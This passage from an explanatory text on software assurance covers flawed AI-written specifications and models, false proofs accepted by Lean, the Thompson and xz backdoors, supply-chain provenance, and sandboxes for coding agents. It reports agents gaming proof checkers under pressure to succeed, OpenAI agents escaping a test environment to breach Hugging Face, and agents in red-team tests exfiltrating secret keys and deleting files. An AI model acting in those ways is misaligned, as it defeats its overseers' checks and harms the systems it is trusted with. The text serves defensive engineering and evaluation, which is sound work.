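The results for program specifications are less encouraging, though they come from older models. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then ran them on the contests' own tests and on inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and other frontier models succeeded on 51.1–57.8%. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures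 these tests caught.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. The machine-written specification required the answer to be as short as the shortest list, but didn't require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9]. The program was correct, so the verifier accepted it along with its weak specification. Across the study, 23.6% of the specifications the verifier accepted failed a test on concrete examples. Only 42.3% passed all three of the study's checks, but some flags may be false alarms, because a check could raise one whenever an attempted proof failed.

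The decompression library's rule D(C(x)) = x is also too weak by itself, because a library that copies files without compressing them satisfies it. An engineer can find such gaps by asking what the simplest program that meets the specification would do, and by checking whether the specification rejects some outputs known to be wrong.

Published specifications need the same scrutiny. *Ground False* audited 367 reference translations in the ProofNet mathematics benchmark and found that 204 were unfaithful, including 104 that were mathematically false.

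### When the model does not match the program

The benchmark *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can model real systems in TLA+, a language for describing programs whose parts run at the same time. In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the benchmark's team recalls asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a protocol called Raft to make the copies agree. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd's code.

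To detect this, the benchmark records what the real system does, splits the recording into single steps, and checks whether the model allows each step. Leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the code.

Claude Sonnet made two opposite mistakes when it modelled ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The servers vote for a leader, and when a server changes its vote, the code replaces the old vote with the new one. Sonnet's model kept both, so it could reach situations that never occur in ZooKeeper. The model also left servers unable to handle messages from a later round of voting, whereas a real server moves to that round and then handles the message. The model therefore never reached situations that arise in every election.

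Including impossible situations in a proof that nothing bad can happen mostly causes false alarms, because the prover has to rule out failures that could never occur. Leaving out possible situations is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed despite a bug that appears only in them.

The 46% applies to language models working without an agent's tools. The team's agent, Specula, which specialises in TLA+, now gets full marks on the current tasks. But the benchmark checks only the steps in the recordings. In one run, the recording contained no example of a certain lock operation, so the benchmark could not check that part of the formal model.

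Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, with a fixed rule for each construct in the programming language. For example, one rule might turn every 32-bit addition in C into an addition that wraps round. Correcting a wrong rule repairs every model that used it, whereas correcting a language model's translation repairs only that translation. Engineers can also prove the translator correct by showing that each rule preserves the meaning of the code, then extending the result to whole programs by induction. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof of this kind for its translation from C to machine instructions.

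A check that takes less work is differential fuzzing, which Andrews and Zhang's agents used to compare their Lean copies of CPython functions with Python itself. How well it works depends on the inputs. Suppose someone models the faulty `room` function with ordinary addition. If the fuzzer picks all three numbers at random from the full range, keeping `used` ≤ `cap`, the model and the C code disagree about a third of the time, but with the 100-byte buffer from the earlier example, they would almost never disagree.

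A proof about a protocol may need a deliberately simplified model. Someone then has to show separately that the model allows everything the code does.

### When the foundations are faulty

Early in 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data, or D(C(x)) = x.

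*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a proved program. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of the proofs would not lead Claude to stop early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used sanitizers and other tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. After 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, it had found no memory errors in the proved code.

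It did find two bugs elsewhere. No theorems covered the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. That code took the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking whether the file was that big. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data could therefore crash the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program could write far past the end of a tiny buffer. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in `room`, but in C++ code that the proofs assumed to be correct. Lean's developers fixed it on 14 April 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

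An attacker could have reached both bugs through the unchecked size in the header. Trying to prove that lean-zip never requests more memory than the file could need would have exposed the missing check, and fixing it would have protected users from both bugs.

The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for formal proof than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code even without proofs, and the unproved archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. The tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed wrong output.

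In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so they could detect wrong output as well as crashes. They found bugs in the other compilers' optimisers, which had no proof, but none in CompCert's proved optimisation passes. They did find some in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and was also unproved.

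### False proofs that Lean accepted

A proof's trusted computing base includes the software that checks the proof. In 2026, researchers found several ways to make Lean accept a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a failure that involved compiled code. Lean functions have a logical definition, which proofs use, and a compiled version, which runs faster. Given an extremely large position, the logical definition of a function for cutting pieces out of text returned an empty piece, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to "prove" that empty text equals non-empty text, and then Fermat's Last Theorem.

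The proof used the `native_decide` command, which makes Lean assume that a compiled program's answer is correct, so Lean's kernel was not at fault. Lean includes that assumption in the list of axioms it prints on request, and a reader who checked the list would have seen that the proof depended on the compiler.

Flaws in the kernel itself are more serious because they leave no such warning. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes one that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July 2026. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. It didn't affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. But six days later they fixed a flaw that did affect comparator, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

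Independent checkers give some protection against such flaws. One of them, nanoda, did not have the flaw of 28 July, but it had recently had an unrelated one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel flaw, built a false proof that got past both Lean and an older version of nanoda. The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* advises people who rely on independent checking to keep both programs up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's flaw because it had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

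In September, the developers fixed three more flaws that OpenAI's models had found, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the kernel flaws, but that lean4lean probably did not have that flaw. In all these cases, at least one up-to-date independent checker would probably have rejected the false proof.

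Lean's developers have also added extra checks to the kernel. Public tests such as Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* now contain known false proofs that every checker should reject. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) proves parts of a checker correct, which has already exposed one flaw.

An engineer who writes an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger any of these flaws, because all three September flaws required a deliberately constructed input. The risk is greater when the proof comes from an agent under pressure to succeed, since an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from one of those flaws. An engineer who accepts a proof from the company's coding agent should therefore run it through comparator and at least one independent checker.

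### A "verified" processor with 11 gaps

SP1 Hypercube produces mathematical evidence that a program ran correctly, so others can confirm the result without rerunning the program. It does this by imitating a RISC-V processor. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified the processor's entire core of 62 instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

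| Instructions | Claimed | Complete, correct proofs | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | One theorem excluded some valid inputs; two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of which also had the wrong specification; one instruction had no theorem |

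The first problem showed up in ordinary testing, when SP1 failed two of the 64 official RISC-V tests that Gunton ran. One failure was for an instruction SP1 had never supported and Succinct had not claimed to verify. The other was for JALR, which makes a program jump to a new address. The processor should add two numbers to get the address and then set its lowest bit to 0, but SP1 left out the second step. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 instead checked whether 1,001 was a multiple of 4, and failed because it isn't.

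The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover this case. The project had also set out to prove only that SP1 never accepts a wrong result. The bug couldn't make SP1 do that, but it could make it crash on a valid program. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

Alex Hicks then used a language model to go through the other theorems. A copying mistake had made one of them assume that the same number was both 0 and 1, which, like 3^x = 5 for a natural number x, can never be true. The instruction was correct, and the theorem was easy to prove once someone removed the mistake. In four other theorems, the specification described reading one byte from memory, but the real instruction reads two or four.

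Succinct's announcement listed several assumptions, including that the memory system behaves consistently. Gunton credits the company for that but still calls parts of the announcement misleading. A customer who read that Succinct had verified the "entire core" would probably not have guessed that only 4 of the 11 memory instructions had complete proofs.

### Are proofs oversold?

Sceptics can cite SP1 as evidence that companies oversell proofs, while defenders can cite lean-zip and CompCert, where the bugs were all in unproved parts. Tolmach and Klaus call the backlash against AI-written proofs "half right". They share the critics' concern about proofs with unchecked models and unreviewed specifications, but think careful work can avoid both problems.

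The defenders' observation is partly true by definition. If a theorem is true and its assumptions hold, any failure must involve something the theorem doesn't cover, even if the theorem is useless. To show that proofs help, one has to compare proved software with similar unproved software, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested CompCert alongside other compilers. Their result is good evidence that a proof can eliminate bugs that years of ordinary development leave behind.

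A proof of one component may do little to protect the user, because an attacker needs only one weak part and will look for it in code the proof doesn't cover. Lean-zip's compression code was probably excellent, yet a 156-byte file could crash the program.

The sceptics are right that people use the word "verified" too loosely, for anything from CompCert to a theorem with impossible assumptions. Their criticism is much weaker against a proof whose specification, assumptions and model someone has reviewed. Such a proof also leaves less to audit. An auditor of lean-zip could spend all their time on the archive reader and the runtime, where both bugs were.

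### Questions to ask about a verification claim

Someone who reads that software is "formally verified" can usually find out what that means by asking these questions:

1. What does the main theorem state in plain language, and could a useless program satisfy it? A library that only copies files satisfies the round-trip rule.
2. What does the theorem assume, and do all valid inputs meet those assumptions? JALR's theorem left out some valid sums. Giving one example that meets every assumption also shows that they don't contradict each other.
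3. How did the developers get the model from the code, and from which version? Gunton notes that the SP1 proofs came without a record of which version of SP1 they described.
4. Which parts of the product have no theorem, and can an attacker reach them? In lean-zip, the answer was the archive reader, which handles every ZIP file a stranger sends.
5. What else has to work correctly when the program runs? Lean-zip depended on Lean's runtime, which had a bug.
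6. Are the proofs finished, and which axioms do they use? Lean marks an unfinished proof with the word `sorry`, and its list of axioms shows whether a proof relies on compiled code.
7. Who has checked the proofs again, and with which programs? This matters most if an AI agent wrote them. The checkers should be up to date and should not share code.
8. Has anyone tested the finished product against an independent standard? The official RISC-V tests exposed the JALR bug that the proof had missed.

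## How do you know you are running the code that was checked?

A team can check the decompression library's source code with tests and proofs and still run a different program. The team's computers run machine instructions that a compiler produced from some copy of the source, often on a computer the team has never seen. If someone altered the source, the compiler or the finished file, the tests and proofs apply to a different program from the one the team is running.

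Engineers deal with this problem by keeping provenance, a record of who produced a piece of software, from what source and by what build process. Provenance shows where code came from, but not whether it is good.

### A backdoor with no source code

Reading a program's source code can't settle what the compiled program does. Thompson (1984) demonstrated this with an altered C compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. In Thompson's first, harmless example, a programmer wants C to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler rejects `\v`, so the new source code has to contain the number 11. After compiling that version once, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The compiler still works, but the number 11 now exists only in the compiled file.

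A backdoor, which is a hidden way past a program's security, can persist in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, it added code that accepted one secret password. When it compiled the compiler, it added both alterations to the new copy. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source. Anyone reading the source of `login` or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but compiling that source with the altered compiler would reproduce the backdoor.

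*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) describes running Thompson's altered compiler on a simulated 1970s Unix. The attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. From the same clean source, the unaltered compiler produced a file of 10,724 bytes and the altered compiler produced one of 12,918 bytes. Thompson had once let another group of Unix developers copy the altered compiler, and they noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself but never found out why. Course notes from NYU record a similar attack in 2009, when a worm infected Delphi compilers.

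Even a proof about the compiled file might not expose such a backdoor. An extra password doesn't make `login` crash, so a proof that `login` never crashes would still succeed.

### Rebuilding the program and comparing the bits

A build is reproducible if the same source, compiler and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then rebuild the library and compare the result with the download. They usually compare hashes, which are short values computed from the files that in practice differ whenever the files do.

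Making a build reproducible takes work, because compilers often put the time, the user's name or the name of a folder into their output. In the Unix experiment, renaming a source file changed six bytes of the compiled program. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) tested the core packages of NixOS, a version of Linux, as they stood on 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. On 12 of those dates, all but one or two packages rebuilt identically.

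A matching rebuild shows that nobody swapped the file after the build, but it doesn't solve Thompson's problem. If everyone rebuilds with the same altered compiler, they all get the same backdoored file, so the rebuilds still match.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let A be the compiled compiler under suspicion and s its source code, and suppose its makers say they built A by compiling s with the same version of the compiler. Let T be the second compiler. The test has three steps:

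1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get another compiler, A′.
3. Compare A′ with A, bit for bit.

B's machine instructions will differ from A's because T translates C differently. But B should behave as s describes, and so should A if it hasn't been tampered with, so the two should produce identical output when each compiles s. If A contains a backdoor that is absent from s, A′ won't contain it and the comparison will fail. If the makers built A with an older version, the tester compiles that version's source in step 1.

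The test assumes that T has no hidden code that affects these two compilations. T can be slow, and it can contain backdoors that other programs trigger. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to make T insert the same backdoor as A, without knowing which compiler the tester will choose. The test also assumes that the compiler is deterministic and that the computers and comparison program have not been tampered with. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor.

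A match shows that the compiled file corresponds to its source. A backdoor written openly in the source would pass, so someone still has to read the source code.

### Signatures and build records

Most users rely on a digital signature instead of rebuilding the software themselves. The publisher makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, so changes made after signing can be detected. It doesn't show which source code the file was built from, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

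SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a scheme for recording how a package was built. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong version; the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
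| L3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing keys away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

The levels grade how hard it is to falsify the record, so a malicious author can still get the decompression library to L3 by publishing it from a well-run build service. Users also have to check the record against what they expect, since a valid record might name a stranger's copy of the repository as the source.

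### The xz backdoor

In 2024, an attack on a real decompression library, liblzma, tested these checks. Liblzma is part of XZ Utils, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch. Useful patches followed. In 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained by email that the project was too slow and needed a new maintainer. These identities were probably invented for the purpose, since their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

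The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added compressed test files to the public repository with the backdoor's machine code hidden inside. A decompression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so these attracted no attention. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release package contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. On suitable machines, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma.

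Some versions of Linux, including Debian and Fedora, load liblzma into the server for ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands without logging in. A proof about liblzma's C code would still have been true, because the build added the malicious code from elsewhere.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh logins were using too much processing time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors in liblzma. He measured a rejected login at 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 without (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The public warning came on 29 March, five weeks after the release, when the backdoored versions were still mostly confined to pre-release versions of Linux.

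### Which checks would have exposed it?

| Check | Result for xz |
|---|---|
| Reading the C code in the repository | Misses it: the malicious code was in test files, and the script that used it was only in the release package |
| Checking the signature | Misses it: Jia Tan signed the package |
| Rebuilding from the release package | Misses it: the rebuilt library contains the same backdoor |
| Diverse double-compiling | Misses it: the compiler was honest |
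| Comparing the release package with the repository | Shows the altered script, among many harmless differences |
| Building from both and comparing the libraries | Exposes it, if the build meets the backdoor's conditions |

The signatures were genuine. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu) confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious packages. Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's xz package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. Anyone who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the package came from a project maintainer.

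A difference between the release package and the repository isn't necessarily a sign of tampering, because maintainers often add manuals and ready-made configuration scripts to a release so that users need fewer tools to build it. Malka therefore proposes comparing the libraries built from each, since harmless additions shouldn't affect them. But when Malka built xz 5.6.1 on NixOS from both sources, the libraries were identical, because the malicious script ran only when it detected a build for Debian's or Fedora's package format. After Malka set one variable to imitate such a build, the library from the release package was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. The check would have caught the backdoor on the systems under attack, but not on NixOS.

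Building directly from the repository would have kept this backdoor out, but that was unusual at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on, and found that only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) finds that restricting what each stage of a build can do would also have kept the backdoor out of liblzma.

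SLSA would have helped if Linux distributors had insisted on L3 packages built from the public repository, because the altered script wasn't in that repository. But Jia Tan could have added it, and the resulting package would have had valid provenance. The requirement would still have been a modest gain, because more people might have read the script in the repository.

Another approach is to test what a new version does. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. Lily raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. It detected backdoors in 90% of trials on individual changes and 83% of trials on whole releases,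 with false alarm rates of 0.2% and 4.3%.

If one release in 10,000 has a backdoor, only about one alarm in 520 would be real at these rates. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because Lily reduces the code a person must review to fewer than a dozen lines. Kokkonis and colleagues believe Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, but the xz attack isn't one of them. The xz backdoor became active only inside the ssh server, so fuzzing liblzma by itself would probably have missed it.

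### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. They used TanStack's own release process, after planting code in a cache, a store of files that the build service reuses between runs. When the release process loaded the cache, the planted code copied a temporary credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

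The TanStack packages' provenance named the correct repository and release process, and its signatures were valid. SLSA (2026) acknowledged that this did not protect users. The attackers got in because a poisoned cache let one run influence another. L3 is meant to prevent this, so a build service that fully met L3 might have blocked this route. GitGuardian reports that attackers also got valid provenance for backdoored packages from another project, AsyncAPI, whose faulty release process stayed in use for 58 days after a contributor proposed a fix.

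If the company had let its coding agent install any package with valid provenance, the agent would have accepted all 84 malicious versions. The rule still helps against someone who uploads a fake package with a stolen password, but the company needs other evidence that a package is safe to run.

### What can a company sign or pin in an agent?

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its program. Pinning a component means fixing its exact version, usually by recording its hash and refusing anything that doesn't match. The company can pin some parts of its coding agent but not others.

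| Part of the agent | What the company can pin or check |
|---|---|
| Model weights on the company's own machines | The exact files, with a signature from the developer |
| Model on a provider's servers | At most a version name, if the provider offers one |
| The company's prompts and instruction files | The exact text |
| Tools installed on the company's machines | The exact files |
| Tools on someone else's servers | The address, but not the code behind it |
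| Downloaded skills | The exact files, but not web pages that a skill tells the agent to read |
| Bug reports and other material read during a task | Nothing in advance; the company can keep a copy |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and developers can sign them like any other file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any size or format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool lists every file in the model with its hash, so changing a single weight makes the check fail. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

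The guarantee covers only what happens after the developer signs. Google (2025) says it depends on nobody having compromised the training infrastructure. Someone who slips harmful examples into the training data is in much the same position as Jia Tan, because the developer will sign the resulting weights in good faith. The checks used on ordinary software are also much harder to apply to models. A user can rebuild the decompression library in minutes, but rebuilding a large model would require its training data and a huge amount of computing, and the result might still differ slightly. Even if it matched exactly, the user would have billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code.

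Signed weights don't help a company whose agent calls a model on a provider's servers, because the company never receives the weights. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data. The company has to trust the provider about which model answered.

Skills are easier to pin because they are small files. In schemes such as Metere's, the signer also vouches for what a skill does, but the signature only shows who vouched for it, not whether they were right.

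### When the provider updates the model

Test results apply only to the exact configuration that the company tested. If the company records the model version, the settings, and hashes of the prompts, tools and skills with each result, it can tell later which results still apply. Without that record, an engineer who counts 3,000 successful tasks in the logs may be combining results from four different agents.

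When the provider replaces the model, the count of clean tests restarts at zero, but evidence about the ordinary software around the model still holds. If the repository's server rejects any change without an engineer's approval, it does so no matter which model proposes the change. Old results can still help the company choose what to test first, since tasks the old model failed are good candidates.

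Some changes may come without notice, so a company can repeat a fixed set of tasks at intervals to look for them. Suppose the agent normally fails 1% of tasks, and the company runs 100 of them and investigates if at least four fail. If the model hasn't changed, the company will investigate 1.8% of the time. If an update has raised the failure rate to 5%, the check will miss it 26% of the time. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the agent will complete all 100 tasks in 61% of checks.

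## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A company that can't predict whether its coding agent will misbehave after a model update can still limit the harm by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. The sandbox reduces the loss from a failure, L, but leaves the chance of failure, q, unchanged, because it doesn't make the agent more careful or better at recognising a malicious bug report.

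This changes how much risk the company can accept, because the limit on q is B/L, where B is the benefit. In the earlier example of a $1,000 benefit and a $1,000,000 loss, the limit was 0.1%. If a sandbox keeps the agent away from the company's databases and cuts the loss to $20,000, the limit rises to 5%. The company then needs 59 clean tests, instead of about 3,000, to show that an agent meets the limit. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks would lose the company an average of $4,000 per task without the sandbox, but earn $900 per task with it.

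These figures assume that the sandbox always holds. If a share s of the agent's failures escapes it, the average loss per failure is 20,000 + 980,000s dollars. The limit on q then falls from 5% to 3.4% when s is 1%, and to 0.85% when s is 10%. An accidental deletion rarely gets past a sandbox, but an attacker looks for weak points, so s is probably higher for attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* (2026).

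### Four kinds of boundary

A program normally opens a file or network connection by sending a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls the machine's memory, files and devices. (Lean's proof-checking kernel is unrelated.) Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle these requests.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts an ordinary running program. Before the agent starts, a launcher gives the kernel a list of the files and connections the agent may use. The kernel then blocks the agent, and any program it starts, from using any other file or connection. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work this way. Because the kernel enforces these limits, the user has to trust the whole kernel as well as the list. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux tool of this kind, sets a target startup time of under ten milliseconds.

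A container also relies on the host machine's kernel, which hides the host's other files, processes and networks from the processes inside the container and limits their memory and processor time. The user has to trust the kernel and the program that sets up the container. Linux has no proof like seL4's, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers on one machine share a kernel and therefore its bugs. gVisor puts a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel, so the user relies mostly on gVisor instead. *Sandlock* notes that some build tools run more slowly or less reliably on it.

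With WebAssembly, a developer compiles a program into instructions for a simple imaginary machine, and a runtime translates them for the real processor. The translated code can use only its own block of memory and can't make system calls. To read a file, it has to call a function that the surrounding application provides. The user has to trust the runtime and those functions. This suits the decompression library, which only needs to take in bytes and return bytes. A memory error could corrupt only the library's own block, and a size limit on that block would stop a small file from expanding to fill the computer's memory. The library could still return the wrong bytes, so the photo viewer might show the wrong picture.

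A coding agent is harder to fit into WebAssembly because it needs compilers, test runners and many other programs, but it can be done. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run an agent's commands in a Linux sandbox. One uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's containers, and one uses a virtual machine.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest with imitation disk and network devices. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still needs a flaw in the monitor, the host's virtualisation code or the processor to get out, so the user has to trust all three.

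A microVM is a small virtual machine that emulates few devices, which leaves less code to trust. *Tracekit Box* reports that the Firecracker virtual machine monitor starts a microVM in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job its own. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that Docker, best known for containers, uses microVMs for its own agent sandboxes.

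### How strong are the boundaries in current products?

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one server with their default settings. The table shows three of their measures:

- how many different system calls each product made to the host while a test program loaded two data-analysis libraries
- how many of 28 probes revealed something about the host, such as a disk's serial number
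- how many security flaws researchers had published over two years in the product's engine, the software that does the isolating.

| Product | Kind | Different system calls | Probes that revealed host details | Published flaws in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 |
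| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 4 |

The microVMs do best on the number of kinds of system call, because fewer kinds leave an attacker less of the host kernel to attack. The counts of published flaws are harder to interpret. All four flaws in Daytona's engine could let code cross the sandbox boundary, but so could three of the four in the microVM engines. Microsandbox's engine has no published flaws, but that is weak evidence of its security, because its developers don't fuzz it and perhaps nobody has looked hard for flaws.

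The bigger difference is in the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Any flaw that an ordinary program can trigger may threaten a container's host, but in a microVM it mostly threatens the guest kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted how many of 14 features linked to past attacks a program inside each sandbox could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in the Daytona container and 12 in Arrakis. Many of the features Arrakis exposes belong to the guest kernel, so its higher count doesn't make it weaker than Daytona. The counts do show how much products of the same kind can differ.

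Products can also be slow to adopt fixes. The engines' developers usually released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but E2B's default for self-hosting customers had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Even a perfect sandbox won't protect a customer database placed inside it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents run commands with the user's permissions by default. If an engineer can delete the production database, so can an agent the engineer runs. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

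For credentials, least privilege might mean a token that expires after an hour and can only propose changes to one repository. A short lifetime protects against a thief who finds the token later, but not against one who uses it immediately, as the TanStack attackers did. Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox is safer. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent has only a placeholder. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's network traffic, inserts the real credential when a request goes to an approved address and removes it from any reply. The agent then can't leak the credential, but can still misuse it by sending harmful requests to the approved address.

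The safe default for network access is to block every destination that isn't on a list. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, describes a microVM sandbox with a switch that blocks all outside traffic except to the service that runs the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, warns that longer lists are riskier because they control where data goes but not what it contains. If the list includes a public code-hosting site, the agent can publish the company's code there.

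Reversible changes limit the damage from mistakes. *Sandlock* can hold back a program's file changes until the user has previewed them and chosen whether to keep them, but it can't hold back the program's emails or payments.

Some sandboxes restrict writing much better than reading. In September 2026, testers for TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* told agents to attack a fake project containing a file of secret keys. They tried four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, and none blocked every attack. Claude Code's built-in sandbox was strong against unwanted writes, but it let the agent read the keys and send them to an outside server. On Linux, a tool called Nono couldn't protect an individual file inside a folder the agent was allowed to use.

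TNG built the other two sandboxes, and both protected the keys. In one, the agent deleted everything inside its container but left the host untouched. A company's tests of its own products are weak evidence that they are better than others, and the products may have changed since. The results are still a good reason to check a sandbox's default settings before relying on it.

### What the coding agent can still damage

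Suppose the company applies all of this to its coding agent. The table lists the settings and what the agent could still do.

| Part | Setting | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A new microVM for each task, with limits on time and memory | Waste the time and computing budget |
| Files | A copy of the repository, without passwords or customer data | Read all the code and ruin the copy |
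| Credential | A one-hour token, kept outside the microVM, that can only propose changes | Submit bad changes for an hour |
| Network | Only the model provider, the repository server and the company's package store | Send code or harmful requests to any of them |
| Result | A proposed change for an engineer to review | Include harmful code that runs elsewhere |

The last row matters most, because the agent's code is meant to leave the sandbox. If an engineer runs the new tests on a laptop, the agent's code runs with the engineer's permissions, perhaps before anyone has read it. The harmful part may be in a build script or a test file, as in the xz attack. The company should build and test the change in a second sandbox until someone has reviewed it.

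Sharing a folder with the sandbox creates the same problem sooner. SideKernel gives the agent access to the user's current folder so that the agent works as it would without a sandbox. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder. Any script the agent changes there is immediately ready to run on the user's own machine.

The figure of $20,000 therefore covers only what the agent does inside the sandbox. If the company puts the agent's code into its product without checking it, a mistake in that code could destroy the same databases. The loss would then be $1,000,000 again, and the limit on q would return to 0.1%.

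### Harm to people outside the company

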